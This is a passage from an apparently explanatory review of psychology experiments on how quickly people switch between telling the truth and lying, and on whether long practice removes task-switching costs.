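In the first experiment, 32 people answered questions about their day, honestly or dishonestly, and then classified a tone as high or low. When the tone came immediately after the answer, they responded 6 to 12 ms more slowly if they had lied, depending on when they received feedback about errors. When it came one second later, the slowing was gone. In the second experiment, 48 people classified letters instead of tones, and the result was less clear. They responded 7 ms more slowly after a lie with no pause and 5 ms more slowly with a one-second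 pause, but the overall effect was of borderline statistical significance. In the third experiment, 64 people classified tones with no pause and responded 11 ms more slowly after a lie.

The experimenters think that checking a response takes up limited mental capacity, so the next task has to wait. The results fit less well with another explanation, that lying makes people more cautious. Research on mistakes suggests that caution takes time to develop, so it should slow people more after a pause, but it did not. Follow-up experiments tried to separate the two explanations by making the tones harder to tell apart. People slowed again, but the tones did not become harder to perceive as intended, so the experiments could not show which explanation was right.

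This slowing adds only a few milliseconds to the next answer. As in the earlier calculation, a delay of *m* after every lie leaves the average switch cost unchanged and makes the two costs differ by 2*m*. A delay of 6 to 12 ms would therefore produce a difference of 12 to 24 ms, but the average difference in the Cardiff experiments was about 53 ms. Cardiff participants also read and confirmed an instruction between answers, which gave the effect time to wear off. Checking can therefore explain only a small part of the difference at Cardiff. It also can't explain why switch costs remain when people do an unrelated task between questions, as Foerster and colleagues found.

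When the experimenters reanalysed the answers from the tone experiments, they also found that the lie effect was smaller after a lie than after a truth, even though a tone or letter came between the two answers. They suggest that people who have just held back the truth are better prepared to do so again. But an ordinary switch cost produces the same pattern. In the invented example from the first section, lies take 250 ms longer than truths when the previous answer was true (1,150 against 900 ms), but 50 ms less when the previous answer was a lie (1,000 against 1,050 ms). Reaction times alone cannot show whether people have adapted to lying or are just slower when they switch tasks.

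### Do good task switchers lie faster?

If switching between truth and lies works like switching between other tasks, people who are good at ordinary task switching should find it easier to lie when lies and truths alternate. The evidence is mixed. Visu-Petra, Miclea and Visu-Petra (2011), in *Reaction Time-based Detection of Concealed Information*, used a Concealed Information Test with pictures from a mock crime. Switching skill was related to the accuracy of people's deceptive answers, but the speed of those answers was related to inhibition, the ability to hold back a response. In another experiment, cited in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars*, better switchers lied faster.

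Skill at switching seems to matter less when people have to be convincing. In *Are Intelligent People Better Liars*, 400 Polish adults did a letter-and-digit switching task adapted from Rogers and Monsell. Each also produced two sincere and two false statements on contested topics, such as whether people should eat meat, and other people judged whether each statement was true. The adults' switch costs did not predict whether the judges believed their lies. Only fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, predicted this, and only for spoken lies. *More intelligent extraverts are more likely to deceive* (2017) also found no relation between switch costs and the odds that a person would deceive (estimate 0, 95 per cent interval −0.27 to 0.28).

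These results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things, including speed, accuracy, credibility and willingness to deceive. A delay of a tenth of a second can affect a timed key press but is unlikely to make a two-minute speech less convincing. Even the studies of speed are only indirect evidence about the switch cost, since a person could lie quickly overall and still slow down when switching between truth and lies. A direct test would compare each person's switch cost in an ordinary task with their switch cost between truth and lies.

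The results for other mental abilities are also mixed. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* cites a study in which people with better inhibition had smaller lie effects, but *Are Intelligent People Better Liars* cites another in which a standard test of inhibition did not predict the ability to lie. A good working memory may even be a disadvantage. Visu-Petra and colleagues found that people with better working memory took longer to respond. In a 2010 study, Farrow and colleagues found that people who were better at updating verbal information in memory told the truth faster but lied more slowly. They suggest that these people retrieved the truth more strongly and so had more trouble suppressing it.

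### Which causes could practice remove?

Practice could plausibly help people set up a task set faster, since familiar rules are quicker to recall. It could also reduce the dominance of the truth, which *The ease of lying* found can change. People would then need to suppress the truth less in order to lie, and less of that suppression would carry over to their next truthful answer. But this would mainly make the two switch costs more equal rather than remove them, because equally strong tasks can still interfere with each other.

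Practice should also reduce checking. *Post-execution monitoring in dishonesty* attributes checking to the conflict between the true and the false answer, which practice can reduce. But if people practise their lies so thoroughly that the truth becomes the harder answer, they should start to check their honest answers more. Part of the delay would then move from the answer after a lie to the answer after a truth.

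Debey and colleagues suggest that after extensive practice of a particular lie, the question could call up the false answer directly, without the liar having to retrieve the truth first. The distractor effect should then reverse, so that seeing the false answer would help a liar more than seeing the true one. With an unrehearsed question, the liar would still have to retrieve the truth and reverse it.

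The conflict between the two rules is harder to remove. If the same question sometimes requires the truth and sometimes a lie, the question does not show which rule applies. After a change, the rule from the previous answer always leads to the wrong response. Practice with both rules strengthens the one the person must ignore as well as the one they need. Every false yes/no answer also involves the reversal that Foerster and colleagues identified as the source of most of their effects, however well the person has practised it.

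People can avoid this conflict if the topic determines whether they lie. Someone who always lies about one evening and tells the truth about everything else can learn one fixed answer to each question, so no question requires two rules. This doesn't work for people who may have to answer the same question truthfully at one time and falsely at another. The best guide to how much practice can reduce their switching cost is long training on ordinary tasks that also require different responses to the same stimulus.

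## Do switching costs survive long practice in ordinary tasks?

Practice makes people much faster at switching between two tasks. But in the long training studies in which people applied two rules in turn, the switch cost never disappeared completely. The mixing cost, the slowing on repetition trials in a mixed block, is easier to remove. The tasks in these studies involved digits, letters, tones and moving shapes, so the results apply to lying only by analogy. The studies are still useful because people practiced for so long, in one case for years.

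### Weeks and years of training

In 2007, Stoet and Snyder had four people complete 23,000 trials each of a task-switching experiment, compared with 640 trials in the lie test on laboratory activities described earlier. The switch cost remained, though it fell in the two participants who did not know the purpose of the study and rose slightly in the two who did. Li, Li and colleagues (2019) cite this experiment among several in which practice reduced the cost, but add that studies consistently report a significant residual cost.

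In *On the minimization of task switch costs following long-term training*, Berryhill and Hughes (2009) taught people two different sets of responses to the same stimuli, using the same keys. Training reduced the switch cost to about 20 ms. Some cost remained even when a cue announced the task several seconds in advance, so a lack of time to prepare cannot fully explain it. After ten months without practice, participants still switched as fluently as they had before the break.

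Strobach, Liepelt and colleagues (*Task switching: effects of practice on switch and mixing costs*, 2012) tested whether practice affects the switch cost and the mixing cost differently. They trained 16 people for eight sessions, a total of more than 7,000 trials. In one task, participants pressed the key that matched a circle's position on the left, in the middle or on the right of a screen. In the other, they heard a low, middle or high tone. Half answered by saying "one", "two" or "three", and the other half pressed a key. Participants could earn bonuses for speed and accuracy.

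The mixed blocks began in the second session. The table shows the costs in milliseconds for the eight people who answered the tones aloud. The figures for the other eight were almost the same.

| | Session 2 | Session 4 | Session 6 | Session 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch cost, circles | 24 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Switch cost, tones | 59 | 33 | 17 | 15 |
| Mixing cost, circles | 5 | −3 | 0 | −5 |
| Mixing cost, tones | 24 | 13 | −3 | −7 |

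Across both groups and both tasks, the switch cost fell from 41 to 10 ms but was still statistically significant at the end. The mixing cost in reaction time disappeared, but participants still made more errors on tones in mixed blocks. In the last session, both groups got 9.8 per cent of the repetition trials in those blocks wrong, compared with 7.5 and 6.3 per cent in blocks that contained only tones.

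Changing tasks may not account for all of the remaining 10 ms. Each switch in this experiment was also a switch between seeing and hearing, and Strobach and colleagues point out that hearing one tone may make it easier to process another.

Strobach and colleagues also report that Berryhill and Hughes trained people for up to 59 sessions and eliminated the mixing cost but not the switch cost. Other studies had eliminated neither cost. Strobach and colleagues suggest that those studies either gave people too little practice or kept changing the conditions during training.

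A later experiment, reported in *Training and transfer effects of extensive task-switching training in students* (Zhao, Wang and Maes, 2018), helps to separate these two possibilities. In it, 31 students trained for about 20 minutes on each of 21 successive weekdays. They saw an X or an O printed in red or green, and a coloured square shown beforehand indicated whether to judge the letter or its colour. On the last day, they took 458 ms on switch trials and 439 ms on repetition trials, a switch cost of about 18 ms. Training did not reliably reduce this cost from the fifth or sixth session onwards.

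The mixing cost also remained, at 16 to 38 ms depending on how long students had to prepare. Too little practice is unlikely to be the reason it remained, because the students had completed 4,473 mixed trials, about as many as Strobach and colleagues' participants (roughly 4,600). But their preparation time changed from block to block, which fits the second suggestion. The two experiments also differed in other ways. For example, Zhao's coloured letters fitted both tasks, while the tones Strobach and colleagues used fitted only one. This difference alone probably does not explain the result, because Berryhill and Hughes's stimuli also fitted both tasks.

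*A large-scale analysis of task switching practice effects across the lifespan* (Steyvers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) uses data from a game on Lumosity, a cognitive training website. Some players had practised far more than any laboratory could ask of them. The game shows leaves that point in one direction and may move in another, and their colour indicates which of the two directions the player should report. The colour appears together with the leaves, so players cannot prepare.

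Steyvers and colleagues studied 1,000 users who had played at least 60 games. Responses became faster with practice, but the first response after a change of task was still slower than those that followed. The researchers also studied 15 of the most active users, who had played between 3,000 and 13,733 games over one and a half to four and a half years. At roughly 70 trials per game, even 3,000 games is about 200,000 trials. The researchers conclude that switching costs persist even after extensive practice.

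### What practice speeds up

People who practise switching seem to learn mainly to prepare faster. In Wendt, Klein and Strobach's *More than Attentional Tuning* (2017), 20 students switched between judging digits as odd or even and judging them as smaller or larger than 5. A cue appeared either 400 or 800 ms before each digit. Over six sessions, the switch cost fell only after the shorter interval. The longer interval gave the students an advantage on switches at first, but this had disappeared by the last session. In the fifth session, switches still took 49 ms longer than repetitions after the short interval and 43 ms after the long one.

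Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern. When students had 300 ms to prepare, their switch cost was 73 per cent lower in the final sessions than in the first. When they had 800 ms, the cost was small from the start and training did not reduce it. If practice mostly lets people do in 300 ms what they could already do in 800 ms, it will have little effect on the residual cost.

Practice does not seem to make the previous task fade faster. Wendt and colleagues discuss an experiment by Meiran and colleagues that separately varied the time from the last response to the cue and the time from the cue to the next stimulus. After practice, people gained less from extra time after the cue, as they would if they had become quicker at preparing. Practice did not change the effect of extra time before the cue, when the previous task could fade but people did not yet know what to prepare for. This suggests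 that practice speeds up preparation for a new task more than it reduces carry-over from the old one.

With practice, people also become quicker at reading the cue. Mayr and Kliegl (2003), in *Differential Effects of Cue Changes and Task Changes on Task-Set Selection Costs*, gave each task two cues, so the cue could change while the task stayed the same. A large part of the usual switch cost came from the change of cue. Practice reduced this part, but not the part that came from changing the task.

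In the Sheffield lie test, every change of task is also a change of colour. If the switch cost fell with practice, participants might only have become faster at recognising what a new colour meant.

Steyvers and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out what the Lumosity players had learned. In the model, each task has a level of activation, *w*, which determines how much that task influences the response. From one trial to the next, *w* moves part of the way towards a target level *a*, at a rate *r*:

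new *w* = old *w* + *r*(*a* − old *w*)

Suppose each task's activation moves 75% of the way to its target on every trial, and the target is 1 for the task a player should do now and 0.2 for the other one. When the task changes, the new task's activation rises from 0.2 to 0.8 on the first trial and to 0.95 on the second. The old task's activation falls from 1 to 0.4 and then to 0.25. The player is therefore slowest on the first trial, when the new task is not yet fully active and the old one still interferes.

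The researchers fitted the model to the players' responses and found that practice raised the target for the relevant task and sped up both changes. Even after 10,000 games, though, practice had not lowered the target for the irrelevant task, so the players had become better at activating the task they needed without getting better at shutting out the other one.

Some of this learning carries over to other tasks. After their 21 days of training on letters and colours, Zhao's students also had a smaller switch cost in a digit task they had not practised, but only at the two shorter preparation times, 300 and 600 ms. A control group, which spent the same period making sand paintings, showed no such improvement. The trained students did not improve more than the control group in working memory, reasoning or resistance to distraction.

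### Monkeys and memorised answers

Stoet and Snyder ran their long human experiment because of a surprising result in monkeys. Their earlier paper, *Executive control and task-switching in monkeys* (2003), reports that trained rhesus monkeys had relatively low switch costs but high interference costs, meaning that the irrelevant task disrupted their performance. People usually show the reverse. Stoet and Snyder first suggested that differences in brain anatomy might explain this. But the monkeys had also practised much more than human volunteers usually do, so they gave people similarly long training and found that the switch cost remained.

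The finding in monkeys is disputed, since a later experiment found clear switch costs in both two macaques and a group of human volunteers. Li (2017), in a doctoral thesis on the sources of switch costs, cites further studies in which monkeys or pigeons switched tasks without a cost. Li examines whether animals do this with a "look-up table", a memorised list of the correct response to each stimulus.

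In an example from Dreisbach, Goschke and Haider (2007), people see the digits 2, 3, 7 and 8 in green or red. They judge whether a green digit is odd or even, and whether a red digit is smaller or larger than 5. If they press the left key for "odd" and "smaller" and the right key for "even" and "larger", they need only eight answers for the whole experiment, one for each combination of digit and color.

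| | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | right | left | left | right |
| Red | left | left | right | right |

Someone who follows the rules has to switch rules whenever the colour changes, but someone who has memorised the table only has to know that a green 7 means "left". They use the same procedure for a red 7 or a green 2, so they have no task set to replace or suppressed rule to revive, and the colour of the previous digit makes no difference.

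Dreisbach and colleagues tested this with coloured words. One group of participants was told to judge whether red words began with a consonant or a vowel, and whether green words named an animal. The other group saw the same words but learned the correct key for each one without being told any rules. Only the group that knew the rules showed a switch cost, responding more slowly when the colour changed than when it stayed the same.

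People who know the rules could stop using them and memorise the answers, especially after thousands of trials with only a few stimuli. Dreisbach and colleagues argue that memorising would be more efficient in a small experiment, but that the results of switching experiments suggest people do not do it. This may explain why humans still show a switch cost after long training. Students who are told two rules may go on applying them for weeks, whereas a monkey has to learn from rewards which response is correct and may never form two separate rules.

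Memorising the pairs might also explain the monkeys' high interference costs. A green 7 and a red 7 look alike but require different keys, so an animal that relies on memory could easily confuse them. However, this explanation is incomplete. Li notes that some people show switch costs even in experiments where they are not switching between tasks, so memorising the pairs does not always remove the cost.

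The method also fails with new items. If a green 6 appears, someone who knows the rule can tell at once that it is even and press the correct key, but someone who has only memorised the table won't know which key to press. They have to learn the response from feedback or work out the rules, and applying the rules means switching between two task sets again.

### Does one switch make the next one easier?

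Recent work at the University of Regensburg suggests that people who have just switched tasks are more ready to switch again. This is hard to demonstrate in an ordinary sequence of trials. A person who goes from task A to task B and back to A may find the second switch easy only because A is still active.

Mendl, Bratzke and Dreisbach (2026), in *Task switching promotes switch readiness*, presented the tasks in pairs, with a break after each pair that lasted until the participant pressed a key. Each pair contained either a switch (such as a number followed by a letter) or a repetition. In the first experiment, with 51 participants, the switch cost was 134 ms when the previous pair had contained a repetition and 88 ms when it had contained a switch. In the second, with 53 participants, it was 115 ms after a repetition and 30 ms after a switch.

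Leftover activation cannot easily explain this. Suppose the previous pair of tasks was B and B, and the current pair is A and then B. If only activation mattered, the switch from A to B should be easy, because people have just done B twice. It should be hard if repeating a task makes people less ready to switch. In both experiments, the switch cost after two Bs was among the highest.

When participants could choose the second task in a pair, they also switched more often if the previous pair had contained a switch. In the first experiment, they switched 29 per cent of the time after a switch and 18 per cent after a repetition.

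However, a switch cost can shrink mainly because people repeat a task more slowly, rather than because they switch much faster. In the second experiment, the average reaction times imply that a previous switch made the next switch about 28 ms faster and the next repetition about 57 ms slower. Two thirds of the reduction therefore came from slower repetitions, because people were less settled in the task they were doing.

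It is less clear whether this readiness extends to different tasks. In a third experiment, participants sometimes went from a pair of number and letter tasks to a pair with shapes and foreign characters. Their switch cost was 116 ms after a switch and 144 ms after a repetition, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a fourth experiment, which focused on choice, switching between one pair of tasks made people slightly more willing to switch between two others (28 against 25 per cent).

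This readiness to switch is a short-term effect, measured from one pair of tasks to the next in people with little practice. Frequent switching over a longer period also lowers switch costs, but Mendl and colleagues cite studies in which this benefit did not extend to new tasks. They leave open whether people actively prepare for another switch or just remain generally ready.

In a second 2026 paper, *Introspection without execution*, Mendl and Dreisbach describe switch costs as reflecting a fundamental limitation of human multitasking and attribute them to both reconfiguration and carry-over. Their participants took 756 ms on switches and 676 ms on repetitions, even though each stimulus fitted only one of the tasks. In a further experiment, participants estimated their reaction times and gave longer estimates for switches even on trials where they had to withhold the response. People thus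 seem to know that switching is slow, although the participants may also have based their estimates on a response they prepared but did not make.

### When the cost persists and when it vanishes

The cost persists when people have two rules in mind and must rely on something other than the stimulus to know which one to use. *A systematic review of task-switching in healthy older adults* reports slower responses and larger switch costs for stimuli that fit both tasks than for stimuli that fit only one. But Strobach and colleagues' participants still had a switch cost after eight sessions, even though it was always clear that a tone did not belong to the circle task. Berryhill and Hughes found that a long warning did not eliminate the cost either.

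The clearest way to eliminate the switching cost is to have people memorise the answers directly, so that they don't need two rules to work them out. This requires a fixed set of items, few enough to memorise. The review also cites a study in which people gained more from practice when the set of stimuli was smaller, possibly because they had memorised some of the answers.

This method is poorly suited to a lie test with many questions. To use it in the Ghent experiment, participants would have to memorise a true and a false answer to each of 72 questions about their day, and many of these 144 answers would soon be out of date. It would be much easier to memorise answers to a few questions whose answers don't change, but participants would need the two rules again if they were asked an unexpected question.

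## What has practice changed in experiments on lying?

Almost all experiments on practice in lying have measured the lie effect, which can stay the same even if the switch cost disappears. This happens when truths and lies are equally frequent and switching slows both equally. Equal slowing is a realistic assumption, since Förster found no significant difference between switching to a lie and switching to the truth in any of three experiments that mixed them.

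Some practice studies kept truths and lies in separate blocks, so people rarely switched from one to the other. Others mixed them but did not report results for switches and repetitions separately.

### Practice that left lies slower than truths

In Johnson, Barnhardt and Zhu's (2005) *Differential effects of practice on the executive processes*, people answered questions about words they had memorised. They always told the truth in one condition and always lied in another, and a third condition was called "random deceptive". Each condition had two blocks of 145 trials. With practice, people lied faster, but their truthful answers sped up slightly more, so the lie effect, the extra time it takes to lie, grew a little.

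The experimenters also recorded the medial frontal negativity, a brain signal that researchers associate with monitoring one's own responses. It weakened with practice when people told the truth, but not when they lied. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the conflict between the true and the false answer is hard to reduce with practice. They predicted that even thousands of trials would probably not remove the extra difficulty of lying, but this was a guess, since their participants had done only 290 trials in each condition.

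Van Bockstaele and colleagues object that the truthful and deceptive blocks came in random order, so a block of truths may have undone any progress in lying. The long blocks also make the experiment unsuitable for measuring a switch cost. The random deceptive condition may have mixed truths and lies, as its name suggests, but the reported practice effect compares the whole condition with the truthful one.

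A more recent study of brain signals, *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior*, also found no benefit from repetition. Participants lied about their plans, and three signals linked to conflict, monitoring and mental effort stayed the same across repeated blocks. Lying may therefore have remained demanding, but these signals do not measure how hard it was to switch from truth to lies.

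In *Practice Effects, Workload, and Reaction Time in Deception*, Vendemia, Buzan and Green (2005) used a design better suited to measuring the switch cost. Over three sessions, people responded to sentences about themselves, and the colour of each sentence indicated whether to lie. Half the responses were lies, mixed in with the truths. The difference in speed between lies and truths stayed constant, but Van Bockstaele and colleagues report that the difference in errors shrank.

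People in that experiment therefore seem to have learned to lie more reliably, but they still lied more slowly than they told the truth. The difference in errors probably shrank because they got better at lying, not because switching got easier, since in an even mix of truths and lies a switch is as likely to come before a truth as before a lie. The published reaction times show that the lie effect did not fall, but not whether the switch cost did.

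### Training that made lies as fast as truths

The largest improvement came from an experiment in which people practised only lying. Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, tested 48 people in China on their own name, birth date and home town, and on three similar details unrelated to them. In the truthful block, participants pressed one key for their own details and another for the rest. In the lying block, they pretended to be someone else and reversed the keys.

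Everyone did both blocks twice. Between the two tests, 16 people did an unrelated task about visual illusions. Another 16 saw how much slower or less accurate their lies had been, and the experimenters told them to lie faster and with fewer mistakes. The remaining 16 received the same information and instruction, then did 360 training trials in three more lying blocks.

The lie effect did not change significantly in the group that did the unrelated task. It fell from 112 to 63 ms in the group that received only the instruction, and from 109 to 16 ms in the group that also trained. After training, people took 505 ms to tell the truth and 521 ms to lie, which is not a statistically significant difference. But with only 16 people, the result is compatible with a remaining lie effect of almost 40 ms.

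Practice probably accounted for only about half of this improvement. The instruction alone reduced the lie effect by 49 ms, compared with 93 ms for the instruction and training together. Some of the extra time people take to lie therefore seems to depend on how hard they try to be quick. Most other practice experiments did not ask people to speed up their lies in particular, which may be one reason they found smaller gains.

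The training also covered only six details. If the training blocks had the same make-up as the test blocks, people lied about each detail 45 times. They could have memorised which key to press for each one. Hu and colleagues did not test new details, so the experiment cannot show whether people had become better at lying about anything else.

It also cannot show what happened to the switch cost, because people switched between truth and lies only once in each test, between the two blocks. They did not practice alternating during the training.

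### Practising with different shares of lies

Van Bockstaele and colleagues tested whether improvements from practice carry over to other questions and last when people lie less often. In their 2012 experiment, used earlier to explain the Sheffield lie test, students did 924 trials: 24 to warm up, 180 before training, 540 during training and 180 afterwards. The analysis covered 42 students in three groups of 14.

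The experimenters divided the 72 questions about the students' day into two sets, balanced and practised. Before and after training, every group lied half of the time on both sets. During training, all groups continued to do so on the balanced questions, but on the practised questions one group always lied, one always told the truth, and the control group still lied half of the time. Lies therefore made up 75, 25 and 50 per cent of the groups' answers in training, respectively. The experimenters did not tell the students about this.

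The table shows the lie effect in milliseconds. It leaves out the practised questions during training, when two of the groups gave only one kind of answer to them.

| Share of lies in training | Balanced questions, before | Balanced questions, during | Balanced questions, after | Practised questions, before | Practised questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 222 | 53 | 180 | 111 | 24 |
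| 50% | 148 | 145 | 171 | 226 | 131 |
| 25% | 163 | 239 | 127 | 189 | 269 |

During training, the frequent liars' lie effect fell from 222 to 53 ms even on the balanced questions, and the difference in error rates between lying and telling the truth fell from 4.6 to 0.6 percentage points. But when lies and truths became equally common again, the lie effect on the balanced questions returned to 180 ms and the difference in errors to 4.8 points. On the practised questions, the lie effect after training was only 24 ms.

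In the introduction to their 2015 follow-up, Van Bockstaele and colleagues write that trained lies remained as easy as truths after the training. They explain in the discussion, but not in the introduction, that this applied only to the practised questions. The students had learned to give particular false answers more quickly, but showed no sign of having become better at lying in general.

Even the gain on practised questions is uncertain. The frequent liars already had the smallest lie effect on these questions before training, at 111 ms. It then fell by 87 ms, but the control group's fell by 95 ms. The clearest contrast was with the students who mostly told the truth, whose lie effect rose by 80 ms. The groups' changes in reaction time did not differ significantly (p = .11), but their changes in errors did.

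The control group also shows how much the results varied by chance. These students lied half of the time on both the practised and the balanced questions, so the two sets differed only in their labels. Yet their lie effect fell by 95 ms on one set and rose by 23 ms on the other. Averaged over both sets, it fell from 187 to 151 ms, so practice with an even mix of truths and lies may have helped slightly, but the lie effect clearly remained.

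The frequent liars' 24 ms is also a rough estimate, because individual results varied widely (a standard deviation of 296 ms). With 14 people, the margin of error is about plus or minus 170 ms. The training was short, and each practised question came up about six times, far less often than the items in Hu's experiment.

Part of the improvement during training may have come from the order of the trials. By the earlier formula, moving from an even mix to 75 per cent lies reduces the lie effect by half the switch cost, even if nobody learns anything. The lie effect should return as soon as the mix is even again, as it did on the balanced questions.

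But switching is unlikely to explain the whole change. A fall of 169 ms would require a switch cost of 338 ms, several times larger than those in the Cardiff experiments. The 76 ms rise among students who mostly told the truth would require a switch cost of 152 ms, which is more plausible. Van Bockstaele and colleagues' other suggested explanations concern how people respond when one kind of answer is rare.

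This experiment could have measured how practice affects the switch cost, because truths and lies came in random order before, during and after training. If trials that followed a catch trial were left out, each student would have had roughly 58 switches and 58 repetitions before the training, and the same number after it. But the published analysis does not separate switches from repetitions. Separating them for the control group would give a first estimate, though a rough one, since the group had 14 people who had practised for only 540 trials.

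### Why practice may help only with particular lies

If people become faster only on practised questions, they are probably remembering their answers. *Binding Lies* (Pfeuffer, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) studied how such memories form. People saw pictures of everyday objects and answered whether each was smaller or larger than a shoe box. When lying, they had to give the wrong answer, such as calling an apple large. A cue before each picture showed which key meant "small" and which meant "large", so the same answer did not always need the same key.

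Each object appeared twice, two to seven trials apart. If people remember which key they pressed for an object, they should respond faster when it requires the same key again. They were faster when they told the truth both times or lied both times. When they lied once and told the truth once, in either order, repeating the key did not reliably make them faster.

In the first two experiments, with 24 people each, one colour always meant "lie" and another "tell the truth", so people might have linked the key to the colour rather than to lying. A third experiment, with 44 people, used two colours for each instruction, so that the colour changed between an object's two appearances even when the instruction did not. People again responded faster with the same key only if the instruction had stayed the same. Pfeuffer and colleagues conclude that people link an object to lying or truth telling,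 and through that to a particular response.

This would explain the pattern at Ghent. A student who has repeatedly answered "no" to "Did you drink water?" when lying can recall that answer the next time they have to lie, without it interfering with a truthful "yes". This practice does not help them lie about "Did you buy a newspaper?", because they have no stored false answer to that question.

People may also remember that they lied. Pfeuffer and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Koranyi and others in which people first answered interview questions honestly or dishonestly. When a question they had lied about reappeared, they tended to recognise the word "dishonest" more easily than "honest", but the result was significant only when the experimenters combined speed and errors into one measure.

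Lying once does not make the next lie easy. In *Binding Lies*, people who saw an object twice improved more the second time if they had first told the truth about it, even when they then had to lie. Pfeuffer and colleagues suggest that people who lie store the true classification together with a signal to suppress it, which slows them when they see the object again. Rehearsal presumably helps only after several repetitions.

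With enough repetition, a lie can become easier to tell than the truth. Förster cites studies by Walczyk and colleagues in which this happened, but only when people always lied or always told the truth in response to a given question, so they never had to change their answer to it.

Pfeuffer and colleagues conclude that remembered responses do not contribute to the switching cost, because a response remembered from lying does not interfere with a later truthful answer. They suspect that the switching cost comes from interference between the intention to lie and the intention to tell the truth. If so, rehearsing particular answers will not remove it, because a person would still have to change intention before remembering the right answer could help.

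This argument has a weakness, because the experiments tested memories formed from one key press a few seconds earlier. After thousands of trials with the same few questions, people might recall the answer directly from the combination of question and colour, as with the memorised table of digits described earlier. The intention to lie would then play no part, and the switch cost could disappear.

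### Practising a different task

Practice in reversing other responses might also make lying easier. In *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects*, Mazzuca, Benassi and colleagues (2021) had 64 students in Bologna respond to sentences such as "The pound is the English currency" or "Bees produce ricotta". Before each sentence, the word "lie" or "truth" appeared for a second, in random order. The students did 72 trials before a training phase and the same 72 after it.

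Three groups of 16 students each did 150 training trials, none of which involved lying. The first group saw squares on the left or right of the screen and had to press the key on the opposite side. The second pressed the key on the same side, and the third responded to the colour of the squares. A fourth group of 16 waited for five minutes instead. The table shows the average lie effects in milliseconds.

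| Training | Lie effect before | Lie effect after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite side | 584 | 392 | 192 |
| Same side | 543 | 476 | 67 |
| Colour | 591 | 452 | 139 |
| None | 539 | 418 | 121 |

Mazzuca and colleagues conclude that practice in suppressing an automatic response made lying easier, because only the group that pressed the opposite key improved significantly. But the other groups also improved, by 109 ms on average, and a significant result in one group does not show that it improved more than the others. The evidence for a difference between the groups depended on which of two models the researchers used. No interactions were significant in the fuller model, which included every combination of factors. The researchers preferred the simpler model, which fitted about as well with fewer parameters.

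The result fits what Foerster and colleagues found about negation. If much of the difficulty of lying comes from reversing the true answer, practice in any kind of reversal could help. Mazzuca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Osman and others in which people did better on a Stroop task after practising deceptive answers. In the Stroop task, they had to name the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour.

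The untrained group's lie effect fell by 121 ms after one earlier round of the same 72 sentences. This drop was not statistically significant, but if it is real, familiarity with the task and the sentences may account for much of the apparent improvement in other short experiments.

Each group followed a single rule throughout its training, so none practised alternating between rules. The tests mixed truths and lies, so the researchers could have measured whether the switch cost changed, but they did not compare switches with repetitions.

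### False alibis

A lie may become easier than the truth even without rehearsal. Förster reports four experiments on false alibis in which participants first carried out a secret mission alone in a room. They drew a triangle and a circle on a sheet of paper, tore the sheet in half and hid the pieces. They then read a letter telling them to pretend they had instead switched on a computer, opened a file and sent it by e-mail.

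They then answered questions about the mission on a computer, mixed with ordinary questions about their day. The colour of each question showed whether to answer honestly or give the opposite answer. On ordinary questions, they followed the colour. On mission questions, they had to protect their alibi by giving its false answer when the colour called for honesty and the true answer when it called for the opposite. They gave true and false answers equally often, so they did not practise one more than the other.

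False answers to ordinary questions were slower and less accurate than true ones, as usual. But on mission questions, the 36 people in the first analysis were faster and more accurate when they denied things they had done or claimed things they had not. This reversed effect was about as large as the normal lie effect on the ordinary questions.

In a second experiment, 38 people answered by sliding a finger across a tablet. On mission questions, their fingers moved more directly towards the alibi's answer than towards the true one. In a control experiment, another 44 people carried out the same mission without an alibi. The normal lie effect returned, so the mission questions themselves did not cause the reversal.

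Förster suggests that people had made the false answer their starting point, or had learned to suppress the true one automatically. To find out which, another experiment displayed the word "yes" or "no" above and below each question, as Debey and colleagues had done. If the false answer had become the starting point, seeing that answer should have helped people give it. But the words made no reliable difference on mission questions, so the cause remains unclear.

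The instructions may explain part of the reversal. On mission questions, the alibi's answer always went with the colour for honesty, and the true answer with the colour for the opposite. People could treat the alibi as the facts and reverse it when they saw the other colour. True answers would then be slow because they required an extra step, as lies usually do. If so, the alibi made the false answer easier to give but did not make it easier to reverse an answer.

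The effect may also vary between people and procedures. In the first experiment, Förster excluded eight of 44 participants because they got at least half of the answers wrong on at least one type of question. Many of the participants excluded across the series had ignored the alibi and answered the mission questions as if they were ordinary ones. In a separate 2018 study by Suchotzki, Berlijn and others, an alibi removed the difference between honest and dishonest answers but did not reverse it.

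The alibi experiments could also have shown whether the switch cost arises because the instruction changes or because people start or stop lying. When an ordinary question and then a mission question both appear in the colour for honesty, the instruction stays the same, but the participant goes from telling the truth to lying. When two mission questions appear in different colours, both the instruction and the honesty of the answer change. Förster's analysis of these experiments averages over the order of the questions, so it does not compare these cases.

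### The missing test of the switch cost

No published experiment appears to have trained people at length in both telling the truth and lying and then compared switches between the two with repetitions. The claim that switching costs persist after practice is therefore an inference.

The most direct evidence is Williams's Experiment 6, in which the switch cost was no smaller in the second half of the session than in the first. But its 18 participants gave only about 400 answers each. People who practised ordinary switching tasks for thousands of trials reduced their switch cost considerably, so several weeks of practice could still reduce the cost of switching between truthful and deceptive answers.

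The experiments that mixed truths and lies evenly add only weak support. Lying remained slower than telling the truth, but that is little evidence of whether people got better at switching.

Most of the evidence that practice doesn't remove switch costs therefore comes from ordinary tasks, such as the digit tasks that Wendt and colleagues studied, where some cost remained after long training. These results are a less reliable guide to lying when people lie about a few fixed topics, because they could memorise what to say.

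Truth telling also differs from the tasks in those experiments because people have practiced it all their lives. In most training studies, people learned two new rules together. Someone who trains equally in truth telling and lying starts with the truth-telling rule already far stronger, so the costs of switching in each direction could change at different rates, even if neither disappears.

Mazzuca and colleagues' public data could provide some evidence, because anyone could sort the trials into switches and repetitions. The group without training would show whether the switch cost falls between a first and a second round of 72 mixed trials. That is far too little practice to show whether weeks of training would remove the cost.

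## How large is the cost when lies are rare?

In most of the experiments described so far, participants lied about half the time. When someone lies only occasionally, nearly every lie follows a truthful answer and is therefore a switch. A rare lie should be slower than the same lie in an even mix of lies and truthful answers, even if the person is no worse at lying. But rare lies also mean few switches, so the total time lost over a conversation could be very small.

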